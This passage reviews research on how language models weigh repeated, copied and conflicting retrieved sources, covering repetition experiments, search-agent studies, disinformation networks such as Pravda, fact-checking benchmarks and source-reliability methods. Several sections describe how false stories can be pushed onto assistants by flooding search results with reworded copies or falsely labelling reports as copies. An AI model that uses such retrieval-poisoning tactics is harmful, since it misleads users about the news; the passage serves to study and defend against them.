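The two small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, since it accepted 93% when the researchers mixed three copies with seven unrelated reports. Some of the drop came from answers that hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Excluding those answers, phi4 accepted 61% of claims with ten copies, still well below 90%. Perhaps so much repetition looks like spam, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

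Models resisted repeated false claims better when they already knew the subject. After seeing three copies of a false version of a familiar fact, phi4 accepted it 24% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%. Models are unlikely to know about breaking news, such as the minister's resignation, so it is closer to the claims about invented people.

### Telling the model about the copying

Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let repetition alone influence the choice. This warning weakened the effect of repetition, especially when the repetition came from a single account, but in most cases it didn't restore the models' original ranking of sources. They got better results by combining a prompt with further training.

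Metales and colleagues gave their models a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The note had little effect on the small models. With the note attached to three copies, Llama 3.2 accepted 74% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 82%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% with three copies but only 20% with ten.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when the note was present, which was an overreaction. Three copies of a wire story should count as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the false claims when given one report. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to doubt the story, though it only meant that the story had one source.

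Letting the model answer "unsure" removes most of the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option for every claim that carried the note about copying, but it also chose it for 89% of the claims backed by a single report without a note. Developers who add such notes should therefore avoid forcing a yes-or-no verdict.

Someone might be able to discredit a true story by falsely labelling independent reports of it as rewrites of one story. When the researchers put this label on three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. The model had no way to check the label. The reverse, labelling identical copies as independent, did not significantly raise any model's acceptance.

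A table listing each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction about what to conclude, worked better than the note for some models. Llama 3.2's acceptance of three copies fell to 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 49%, but phi4's stayed at 88%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still rejected nearly everything. It might help to tell the model what evidence remains as well as what to discount, with wording such as "These eight newspapers rely on the agency's report, so count that report once," which nobody in these studies tried.

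A model may also use evidence that it can recognize as bad. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) asked models to check proposed answers to logic puzzles. In separate trials, they asked the models to solve the puzzles with the same answers supplied as outside evidence. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when checking. The people in the 2019 consensus experiments similarly endorsed the rule about separate sources and then failed to apply it.

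### How the software divides the evidence

The software that passes search results to a model can change how much weight the model gives them without changing their wording. It may split a long article into several records or combine short pages from different sites into one. Liu and colleagues tested both changes on four small open models.

In one test, 160 words from a single source appeared either as one record or as four records of 40 words, with the same words in the same order. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the other test, merging words from four sources into one record lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

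Some of this effect came from the extra headers and identifiers that four records have compared with one. To control for this, the researchers gave both layouts six slots, the same headers and the same total length. Dividing the text among more slots still increased its influence in all 16 comparisons, but only by 0.6 to 13 points.

Splitting or merging records can have opposite effects on different models. In a further test with fictional products, splitting one source's claims into four records helped those claims with three models but hurt them by 4 points with Mistral-7B. Merging four independent sources reduced their influence with three models but raised it by 4 points with Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B figure is an average across two record orders. Merging lowered the sources' influence by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the other. A developer therefore can't correct for splitting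 with one adjustment for all models.

Suppose the software splits the agency's long report about the minister into four excerpts and passes on the ministry's one-line denial as a single record. Many of these models would then give the agency more weight just because its article was long. Grouping the excerpts by origin before the model reads them avoids this, if the grouping is correct.

Kawada and Kellis found that two agreeing messages have less than twice the effect of one on a model's answer. When outside evidence arrives, models put less weight on the answer they were already inclined to give. A reasoner who followed Bayes' rule would keep the full weight of 1, but nine models kept between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. Kawada and Kellis's theory implies that a second message also reduces the weight of the first, and their tests with successive messages confirmed this.

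Suppose a model gives earlier evidence a weight of 0.4, starts at even odds, and reads two reports that each have a likelihood ratio of 4. Its odds are 4 to 1 after the first report and 4^0.4 × 4, or about 7 to 1, after the second. If the reports are independent, the correct odds are 16 to 1 and the model is underconfident. If the second report copies the first, the correct odds are 4 to 1 and the model is overconfident. The measurements of this weight come from arithmetic, so it could be quite different for news.

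### Copies that end the search early

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what the model read. When a model runs its own searches, copies of a report can also keep better evidence from reaching it.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) planted false claims in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They asked models questions that took more than one step to answer, such as where the director of a film was born. The passage that gave the true answer stayed in the collection. Each search returned three passages, and a model could search up to four times.

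With one false passage in the collection, the models switched to the false answer on 29% to 48% of the questions they had previously got right. With eight paraphrases of it, they switched on 58% to 66%. Bigger models did no better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 switched on 63% of these questions, and the 7-billion-parameter version on 61%. A prompt warning the smaller model about bad sources didn't help either.

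The eight copies did harm mainly by keeping the models from finding the true passage. They filled the top search results, and the models stopped searching once they had a passage that stated an answer. Three versions of the smaller model found the true passage on 53% to 72% of these questions when there was one copy, but on only 20% to 31% when there were eight.

Eight copies misled a model on 70% to 85% of questions when it didn't find the true passage, but on 25% to 34% when it did, about the same as one copy did. The questions on which a model found the passage may have been easier, but the comparison suggests that searching again for the original evidence would often help more than a cleverer way of weighing the first three results.

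The models stopped searching just as early when the copies were true as when they were false. One model trained to search averaged 2.5 searches on the original collection and 1.9 after eight copies of either kind were added. True copies raised the models' accuracy from about 17–26% to 48–57%, while false ones reduced it to 5–9%. Training on ordinary questions can therefore reward a model for stopping at the first stated answer, because that answer is usually right.

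*GraphEcho* (2026) found that when models gathered evidence by following links between facts, repeated evidence consistently led them to return to paths they had already explored. It also affected their verdicts, but to differing degrees.

Some newer models seem to resist repeated falsehoods much better. EchoNet, a test of nine open models, includes cases in which several fake pages repeat a falsehood that one reliable source contradicts. Daily News' *EchoNet Benchmark Tests 9 Open LLMs on Spotting Misinformation in Agentic Search*, a brief unsigned summary, reports that the models easily spotted isolated lies, but that surrounding the real source with fake pages cut average accuracy by 22 points. Fake pages never fooled GLM 5.2 or Qwen3.8. If those two lost no accuracy, the other seven lost about 28 points on average. Models are therefore commonly misled by multiple false pages, but this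 is probably avoidable.

### Networks that publish one story on many sites

Someone who wants assistants to repeat a false story can exploit several of these weaknesses at once by publishing many reworded copies on separate sites. The copies appear under different outlet names, the rewording hides the copying, and the pages can fill the search results. This can work even if few people read any of the sites.

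The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of around 150 sites that spreads pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had published, and the chatbots repeated them in about 33% of their answers. A broader NewsGuard audit in August 2025 found that chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024, but had stopped declining by August 2025.

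An ordinary user would probably encounter false stories much less often. NewsGuard asks specifically about false stories that are already spreading, and in some prompts it assumes the story is true or asks the chatbot to write an article promoting it. The company also sells its data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got much lower figures in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, which tested four chatbots on claims linked to Russian disinformation. Only 5% of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8% cited a Kremlin-linked site, often with a warning. They concluded that chatbots cite such sites mostly because reputable outlets have published little on the subject, not because the network has manipulated the models.

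That explanation fits the search experiments, in which false copies did the most harm when the model hadn't found better evidence. But a network can look for subjects with little coverage, or invent an event that reputable outlets have no reason to mention. Both audits tested models that companies have since replaced, so the rates for today's assistants may be quite different.

False stories could also enter a model's training. Metales and colleagues simulated a small model that keeps learning from news reports, and compared rules for deciding which claims it should learn. In one attack, a false story appeared once and then in ten identical copies. In another, the copies were reworded. In a third, two sources coordinated on a false story without copying each other. The table shows the share of claims that each rule accepted:

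| Rule | True claims | Lies: identical copies | Lies: reworded copies | Lies: coordinated sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two apparently separate reports | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Ask phi4, showing it every report | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| Ask phi4, showing it one report per group of copies | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, showing it every report | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
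| Ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, showing it one report per group | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |

Requiring three reports before accepting a claim is the worst rule for guarding against copied reports. It rejects most true claims, because few of them get that much coverage, and accepts any lie that has been copied enough times. Removing copies before a model judges the claim works better and loses few true claims. This helps Gemini 2.5 Flash less than phi4, because Gemini already tends to accept a claim from a single report.

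Removing copies had no effect on reworded lies in this simulation, because the software matched only text. The researchers later inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and also compared the names and figures in them. With one report per group, phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 57–67% to 9% for identical copies and 14% for rewordings. It fell only to 34% when the rewritten articles also contained invented details. The filter also reduced phi4's acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.2's by 10 in a similar test.

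Once the learning model had accepted a lie, further copies made little difference. It learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. At least in this small simulation, most of the protection against lies has to come from deciding which claims to accept.

Removing copies can't stop a coordinated attack in which each site writes its own article. Two sites can agree to report that the finance minister has resigned, then each cite a different unnamed official. To catch them, a model would need evidence from outside the two articles, such as a record of the sites' earlier coordination or a statement from the ministry.

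## Tests of models on conflicting retrieved sources

Most of the repetition experiments used invented people and outlets. Researchers have also tested models on real search results that contradict one another, which is closer to what happens when someone asks an assistant about the news. These tests are harder to score because an answer can accurately report what a web page says and still be false.

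In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) searched Google for the false story that Paul Pogba had retired from international football over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. The results included a page from Iran's Mehr News Agency that supported the story and a BBC page that contradicted it. If an assistant answers that Pogba retired and links to Mehr, its answer is wrong even though the linked page supports it.

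A full test would therefore score four things separately, and four possible answers about Pogba show how they come apart:

| Answer | True | Cited page supports it | Sides with the better source | Reports the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pogba retired," citing Mehr | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Pogba didn't retire," citing Mehr | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Reports differ on whether Pogba retired," citing both | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
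| "Pogba didn't retire, according to the BBC, though Mehr reported that he had," citing both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The answer that reports differ is true but not much use, because it leaves the user to choose between the BBC and Mehr.

The more credible source is usually right, but not always. On the evening of AP's false alert about Poland, a model that trusted AP over a local radio reporter would have sided with the more credible outlet and been wrong. A benchmark that grades answers only by what turned out to be true can't distinguish such bad luck from bad judgement.

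### Outlets of differing credibility

Ge and colleagues built their benchmark, CONFACT, from 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already judged true or false. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, searched Google for it in September 2024 and kept the top ten pages. GPT-4 then labelled each page as supporting or rejecting the claim. For 611 claims it found pages on both sides, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them.

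Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that look doubtful, so the right answer is "No" for 486 of the 611 questions, and a program that always answered "No" would score 79.5%. Ge and colleagues tried 54 combinations of model and method on these questions, and only six scored above 79.5%, none by more than 1.2 percentage points.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide here. A better one is macro-F1, which scores the "Yes" and "No" questions separately and averages the two, so a program that always answered "No" would get only about 44 out of 100. The table shows macro-F1 for three small models, using outlet descriptions and ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC):

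| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, nothing about the outlets | 66.1 | – | 70.8 |
| Direct answer, low-rated outlets removed first | 66.3 | 69.9 | 71.0 |
| Direct answer, passages ranked partly by credibility | 62.8 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Direct answer, with a description of each outlet | 68.0 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, nothing about the outlets | 68.5 | 67.7 | 71.5 |
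| Step-by-step reasoning, with a description of each outlet | 68.3 | 67.8 | 73.9 |

(The paper gives 46.0 for the missing Qwen2 score. This is probably a misprint, since removing low-rated outlets left the model's accuracy exactly the same but supposedly raised its macro-F1 to 69.9.)

Descriptions of the outlets helped most when they appeared next to the passages as the model wrote its answer. Even then, they added about two points, and they improved step-by-step reasoning only with Mistral. The paper's text mentions a ten-point gain for Llama, but no comparison of the same prompt with and without descriptions shows one.

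Ranking passages by credibility made results worse. The models read only five passages per question, so a passage from a highly rated outlet can displace a more useful one even if it has little to do with the question. Removing low-rated outlets made little difference. This supports keeping a tabloid's page and telling the model what kind of outlet it comes from.

MBFC doesn't cover every site, so Ge and colleagues also had a language model research the missing outlets and write descriptions of them. The descriptions didn't consistently improve results. In one case, the blog Tax Research UK was described as highly reliable. The model answering the question then relied on the blog rather than the fact-checking charity Full Fact about whether Britain's deficit had fallen, and gave the wrong answer.

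In a sample of 50 wrong answers, Llama often gave the majority's answer, for instance when three poor sources contradicted one authoritative source. CONFACT doesn't record which pages copied one another, so it can't show whether the three poor sources were independent.

The questions are also hard for people. Four language researchers who judged a sample of 20 claims were right only about half the time, whether or not they had MBFC's descriptions, and they often answered "unsure". The sample is tiny, but problems with the evidence may partly explain the low scores. The human annotators also rated as trustworthy about 70% of the misleading sources that MBFC had flagged as unreliable.

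The models date from 2024 and have about eight billion parameters or fewer. A stronger model of that period, GPT-4o mini, scored 70.4 with step-by-step reasoning and 71.3 when it also had the descriptions. Current models would probably do better, but nobody seems to have published their scores.

### Handling each kind of conflict

CONFACT's questions all have a right answer, but many real disagreements have none or have one that changes over time. Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark, CONFLICTS, from their list of conflict types to test whether a model handles each type as it should.

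The 458 questions come from earlier collections, with about nine search results each. Two annotators agreed on a label for each question and a third reviewed it:

| Type | Questions |
|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 |
| Compatible answers that complement one another | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 |
| Outdated information | 62 |
| Misinformation | 5 |

With an ordinary prompt, the models did well on the usual measures. Depending on the model, the cited pages supported 90–99% of their factual sentences, and 87–92% of answers included the correct fact when there was one. But only 59–68% of answers handled the disagreement in the recommended way.

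One question is when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. A model answered that it premiered on April 4, 2017, and was released on May 30, 2017, with a citation for each date. A page gave May 30 as the release date, but the season ended that day. The answer would pass the usual tests because it contains the correct date and each cited page gives the date attributed to it, even though the answer presents an error as a second fact.

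Models had the most trouble with conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning before it answered, handled only 36% of these questions properly, usually because it gave only one side or strongly favoured one. Asking it to first identify the type of conflict raised this to 73%. On questions where the sources agreed, the same step lowered its score from 78% to 75%. The common mistake on these questions was expressing doubt where there was none. A general instruction to mention disagreement would probably reduce one-sided answers but make this mistake more common.

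A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, which is awkward because another version was among the models tested. The grader agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample of 100 answers.

CONFLICTS has only five false reports, so it provides very little evidence of how models handle them. A model that handled four of the five correctly could have a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Cattan and colleagues attribute the small number to search engines, which try to keep misleading pages out of the top ten. The small number is encouraging for ordinary questions, but less so for breaking news, where a false report may come from a leading agency.

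*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that as many as 25% of unambiguous questions can bring up conflicting pages on Google. The study's annotators worked from search snippets, so some of these conflicts may not exist in the full pages. Cattan and colleagues found that snippets about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but in the full articles these dates referred to different events in the company's history.

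### Scoring whether an answer admits the conflict

The usual way to check a long answer is to split it into single claims and ask whether any retrieved page supports each one. This method passes "Pogba retired" because Mehr supports it, and the BBC's page doesn't affect the result. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking each claim against every page separately and labelling the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant.

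They then calculate two scores, both better when lower. The first is the share of claims that have at least one supporting page and at least one contradicting page. The second is the average, across claims, of the share of supporting and contradicting pages that contradict the claim. In their worked example, all six claims in an answer have some support, so the older method gives the answer a perfect 1.0. But four of the claims also have a page that contradicts them, so the share in conflict is 0.67.

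The labels are fairly accurate. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly detected whether a claim had evidence on both sides in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers examined 50 of its apparent errors and found that 28 were mistakes in the answer key.

Whether the score rewards good answers is more doubtful. It treats all pages alike, as Liu, Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge. The BBC supports the claim "Pogba didn't retire" and Mehr contradicts it, so the claim counts as conflicted and gets a ratio of 1/2. If eight more sites copied Mehr's story, the ratio would worsen to 9/10, although the evidence would be the same. "Reports differ on whether Pogba retired" would get a perfect 0, because every page supports at least part of it. The method therefore favours the vague answer over the good one.

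The share of conflicted claims also leaves out claims that every page contradicts, because a claim counts as conflicted only if at least one page supports it. The ratio does capture these claims.

Subject to these reservations, the results suggest that prompting has little effect. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues gave three models conflicting pages on 100 disputed subjects and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. When the prompt didn't mention conflict, 51–54% of the claims had evidence on both sides. A brief request to be cautious reduced that by one to two percentage points. Detailed rules on hedging and attribution did no better overall, and with Qwen3-32B they raised the figure to 56%.

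The reports written under the detailed rules may be better than their scores. A model that follows these rules will write sentences such as "one site reports this, another reports that". The software splits such a sentence into separate claims, each taking one side, and may count both as conflicted, even though a reader would think the report balanced.

Telling a model exactly where its sources disagreed, then asking it to answer again, worked better than a general instruction to consider the evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for the general instruction. The other three models scored about one point higher than they did with the general instruction.

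This kind of feedback can also mislead a model. One model, asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal. After learning that its sources conflicted, it switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages said chewing was banned. Knowing that sources disagree doesn't help a model much if it then counts pages. In a small trial, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues had a model assess how trustworthy each page was before answering again, but its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

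### Recognising a reliable source and using it

Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein found in 2024 that models were swayed mainly by how closely a page matched the question, and largely ignored signs of reliability such as scientific references or a neutral tone. But some newer models respond strongly to reliability, at least when the text states each source's record.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In the main test, two observers contradict each other. One was right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, in a separate conversation, which report it believes. They then swap the two records and change nothing else. The swap has an effect of 100 points if the model's choice always moves to the observer who now has the better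 record, and 0 if the choice never changes.

A source that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin. If nothing else separates the two reports, the model should always believe the other observer, so the ideal effect is 100. Another test measured how much more a model was swayed by reports from separate records than by reports from a shared one (a record here is something like a photograph or a log). These are the results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

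| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records of accuracy | Effect of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

All seven could tell which source was better, but the Qwen models and GPT-5.4 made almost no use of it.

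The measured effect of separate evidence depends heavily on the set-up. It moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 1 point in this test, but by 42 points in a simpler one where two messengers passed on either the same record or two different ones. For Qwen3.5-27B, the effect rose from 9 points to 59. In the simpler test, repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2 points, and adding a second messenger with the same report moved them by 6. Zhang and colleagues therefore found much better resistance to copies than the repetition experiments did. A likely reason is that their scenarios state where each report came from, which newspapers seldom do.

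Some models were also affected by the order of the reports on the page. For Qwen3.5-27B, changing which report came first had nearly as large an effect (44 points) as changing which event happened later (52 points). GPT-6 Sol followed the time of the event almost perfectly and ignored the order on the page. This matters for news because search results rarely appear in the order the events happened.

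The researchers then tried to make three Qwen models use what they knew. Restating the relevant facts in prose at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26 in Qwen3.5-27B, and from 5 points to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging the same facts by source added little. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both 27B models. In the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the effect stayed near zero throughout, although the rule made the model more responsive to separate evidence.

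These findings may help explain the small gains in CONFACT, where the models received descriptions of the outlets and a general request to take credibility into account. A developer might get better results by adding a specific rule, such as how many low-rated reports it takes to outweigh a wire service's report. That is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues used invented scenarios and tested the rule on models from only one family.

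### When the pages carry no names

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gathered 15,058 web pages on 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and took one paragraph from each, leaving out the site's name and date. The four models tested therefore had only the text to judge by.

When every paragraph opposed a model's initial answer, several paraphrases of one paragraph changed that answer more often (70–77% of the time) than paragraphs from different pages did (63–68%). With only one or two paragraphs, different pages changed it more often. Repetition also had less effect once the model had been given a paragraph on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then gave more weight to different pages than to paraphrases, but some smaller models still didn't.

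Part of the advantage may come from the quality of the text. A model had rated three-quarters of the pages as weak evidence, and one paragraph listed as evidence on the diamond industry is only a bibliography entry. A clean paraphrase could be more persuasive than that even if it weren't repeated.

Naphade also asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to find out. The model picked the right one on 26% of 200 questions. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time, since each question had roughly nine documents. So an assistant's explanation that it relied mainly on Reuters is weak evidence of what determined its answer. Rerunning the question without the Reuters page would be a better check.

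### Preferences for named outlets

Real search results name their sources, and those names influence models' judgments. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, showed 12 models pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were labelled with different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. They varied the order so that position couldn't explain the choices.

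Many models consistently favoured certain outlets. The larger models mostly had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank outlets in a similar order. That fits the finding that models' ratings of news sites agree with one another more than with experts' ratings.

Preferring one outlet over another isn't a fault in itself. A reader with two equally well-written stories and no other information would sensibly prefer the one from Reuters. The experiment measures whether models prefer some outlets but doesn't test whether those outlets are more accurate.

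In some fields, the models' preferences adapt to the subject. Models chose *The New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. They adapted less for news, perhaps because most outlets cover many subjects, though a news outlet's accuracy also varies by subject.

Some preferences depend on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-4.1 Nano chose AP's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when the label gave the service's name, but in only 53% when the label gave its handle on X. Models also judged an outlet differently depending on whether they were told its age or the year it was founded. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit these associations by choosing a name or address close to a trusted outlet's. The software can prevent some of this by looking up the site's address in a fixed list and giving the model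 the outlet's proper name.

As in other experiments, the models' stated preferences often differed from their choices. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but tended to choose stories from outlets with more. In a test with real articles from AllSides, a site that pairs left, centre and right coverage of the same event, the outlet's name influenced the models' choices more than the article did. Telling them to disregard the source made little difference.

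A model's preference for particular outlets can look like political bias. In 2025 Sunhao Dai and colleagues reported that models cited left-leaning outlets more often than ordinary search rankings would, and traced this to the outlets' names rather than the slant of the text. Khan and colleagues likewise found that estimates of a model's political leaning change substantially after accounting for its outlet preferences. A model may cite *The New York Times* often because it rates the paper as reliable, regardless of the paper's politics. Users would still see more left-leaning coverage, and whether that is justified depends on how accurate the outlets are, which neither study measured.

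### Audits of assistants answering the news

Laboratory tests give the model a set of pages to read, while an audit of a finished assistant also covers its search engine, its choice of pages and its citations. The largest such audit on news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

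They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or wrong attributions, affected 31%, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. At least 11% of the answers therefore had a serious sourcing problem without a major factual error. These resemble the answer that is right about Pogba but cites Mehr. A user who checks the link will wrongly conclude that the assistant made the claim up, or will give up on checking.

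The average combines very different results. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. All four companies have since changed their models, so these figures don't show which assistant is best now, but they do show that poor sourcing on that scale was avoidable even in 2025.

The audit provides less evidence about how assistants choose between outlets, because the questions included a request to use the participating broadcaster's reporting where possible. The graders worked for the organisations whose journalism the assistants were summarising, so they had the expertise to catch subtle distortions but also a stake in the result.

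### The test that is missing

None of these studies varies credibility, independence and truth separately on real news:

| Study | Material | Credibility | Independence | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Real web pages | Rated, and shown or hidden | Not recorded | Known |
| Cattan and colleagues | Real web pages | Not varied | Not recorded | Known for 228 of 458 questions |
| Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (reports) | Real web pages | Ignored | Not recorded | Not scored |
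| Zhang and colleagues | Invented scenarios | Varied | Varied | Known only when a trusted record settles it |
| Naphade | Real paragraphs without names | Hidden | Copies compared with different pages | Not scored |
| Khan and colleagues | Matched and real articles | Outlet names varied | Not varied | Not scored |

The gap matters because true stories in real news tend to get coverage from better outlets, more independent reporting and more pages, so a model could score well by relying on any one of the three. If it only counts pages, this won't show up on the benchmark until a false story spreads widely.

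A better test could start with real news stories that broke after the models' training ended, half later confirmed and half later shown to be false. For each story, the researchers would prepare several sets of pages. In some sets, three articles would rely on the same official, and in others, each would rely on a different person. The researchers would also swap the outlets' names, so that a wire service's article sometimes appeared under a tabloid's name and vice versa.

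False stories with several independent origins would be the hardest set to fill, because few exist. Even AP's Poland alert may have had only one origin. Researchers would probably have to write some of these articles themselves, which would make the test less realistic.

The models should also state how confident they are. A yes-or-no answer wouldn't show whether three copies of a report had raised a model's confidence from 80% to 99%, because the model would answer "yes" at either level.

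## Training models to weigh sources

Some of the models in these tests could identify the more reliable source but still gave its report almost no extra weight. A developer can try to correct this in three ways. Before the model reads the pages, software can rank, remove or group them. While the model reads, software can label each page's credibility or change how strongly the model attends to that page. The developer can also train the model further, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers.

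Methods that rank or remove pages before the model reads them work with any model, so they are the easiest to add. But they require some measure of reliability, and many outlets have no rating. Several research groups have tried to estimate reliability from how often sources agree.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, adapt a voting method from crowdsourcing. Their system, RA-RAG, has a model answer a set of test questions from each source's documents separately. It gives the sources equal weights at first and chooses the answer to each question by weighted vote. It then sets each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the chosen ones, ignoring questions the source doesn't cover. It recalculates the weights and repeats the process until they settle. Dong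 and colleagues used a similar method to merge facts from contradictory websites.

RA-RAG gives each of N sources a weight of N times its estimated reliability, minus 1. In one example, it checks six sources for when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* began. Two give November 2018, one gives November 2017, and three give no answer. A simple vote wrongly picks 2018. The two sources for 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights are 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The source for 2017 has an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so RA-RAG correctly picks 2017.

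In a simulation with nine sources, simple voting did much worse once more than four of them were wrong 90% of the time, while RA-RAG still performed well. Hwang and colleagues also tried RA-RAG on two politicians and a breaking-news account on X, using Google News to cross-check their claims. The true shares of accurate claims were 17%, 61% and 74%. RA-RAG estimated them at 18%, 54% and 66%, which was close enough to rank the three correctly.

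Unlike the method of Dong and colleagues, RA-RAG has no step for detecting copying. Suppose five outlets each answer ten questions. Three print the same feed, which is right on six. The other two do their own reporting and are each right on nine. The three identical answers win every vote, so after one round the feed and its copies are rated 100% reliable. The two careful outlets are rated 60% or less, because they match the feed on at most six questions (if they never share its mistakes). Further rounds strengthen the error. If software merges the three copies first, the careful outlets outvote the feed whenever they are both right, and the feed's rating falls to about 60%. This problem could not arise in the RA-RAG tests, because the simulated sources differed only in how often they were right and how many questions they covered.

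*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, which subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. To test a source, a model summarises the other sources, splits the summary into claims, and records whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each one. The source's own page plays no part in choosing the claims, so its author can't steer the test. The source's score is how often it agrees with another source about the same claim, minus how often its position on one claim matches the other's position on a different claim. The software drops sources with low scores and writes a new summary from the rest.

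The subtraction keeps sources from scoring well by giving the same response to everything. Two sites that contradict every claim agree 100% of the time, whether they are judging the same claim or different ones, so they score 0. Two careful sources that are each right 90% of the time, when half the claims are true, agree 82% of the time on the same claim and 50% of the time on different ones, so they score 0.32.

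Copied pages can pass this check. Two copies of a page always agree on the same claim but match only about half the time on different claims, so they score 0.5 with each other. That is higher than careful sources score with each other, even if the copied page is right no more often than chance. With four careful sources and three copies of such a page, each careful source averages 0.16 across the other six and each copy averages 0.17, so all seven pass the 0.06 cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used. They acknowledge that near-duplicates violate the method's assumptions and recommend removing them first.

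On a set of Google queries, the method raised the share of correct answers from 25% with an ordinary summary to 72%, and on a second set from 16% to 77%. The best majority-based method got 39% and 38%. But each question came with seven sources that a model had written for the test. Four were accurate paraphrases of the same reference text, one was a terse correct answer, and two were false, one of them with hidden instructions for the model. Because the four sources that the method rewarded had one origin, it would presumably have rewarded four paraphrases of a false page too. Removing duplicates by meaning would have merged the four good sources into one.

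Agreement plays a smaller part in the system that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *ConflictRAG*. The system first detects whether two documents conflict and whether the conflict is about facts, dates or opinions. For factual conflicts, a model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The system gives more weight to the criteria on which the documents differ most. Its accuracy in answering questions was 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points higher than the best rival's. On 200 factual conflicts, it chose the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a model simply picked one.

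Wang and colleagues warn that the consistency score may favour a wrong majority. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 2.1%, so a developer who can't detect copies could reasonably leave it out. *CrEst* (2025) has no such option, because it estimates a document's credibility from how closely its meaning resembles that of the other retrieved documents. Copies of a document therefore raise its estimated credibility.

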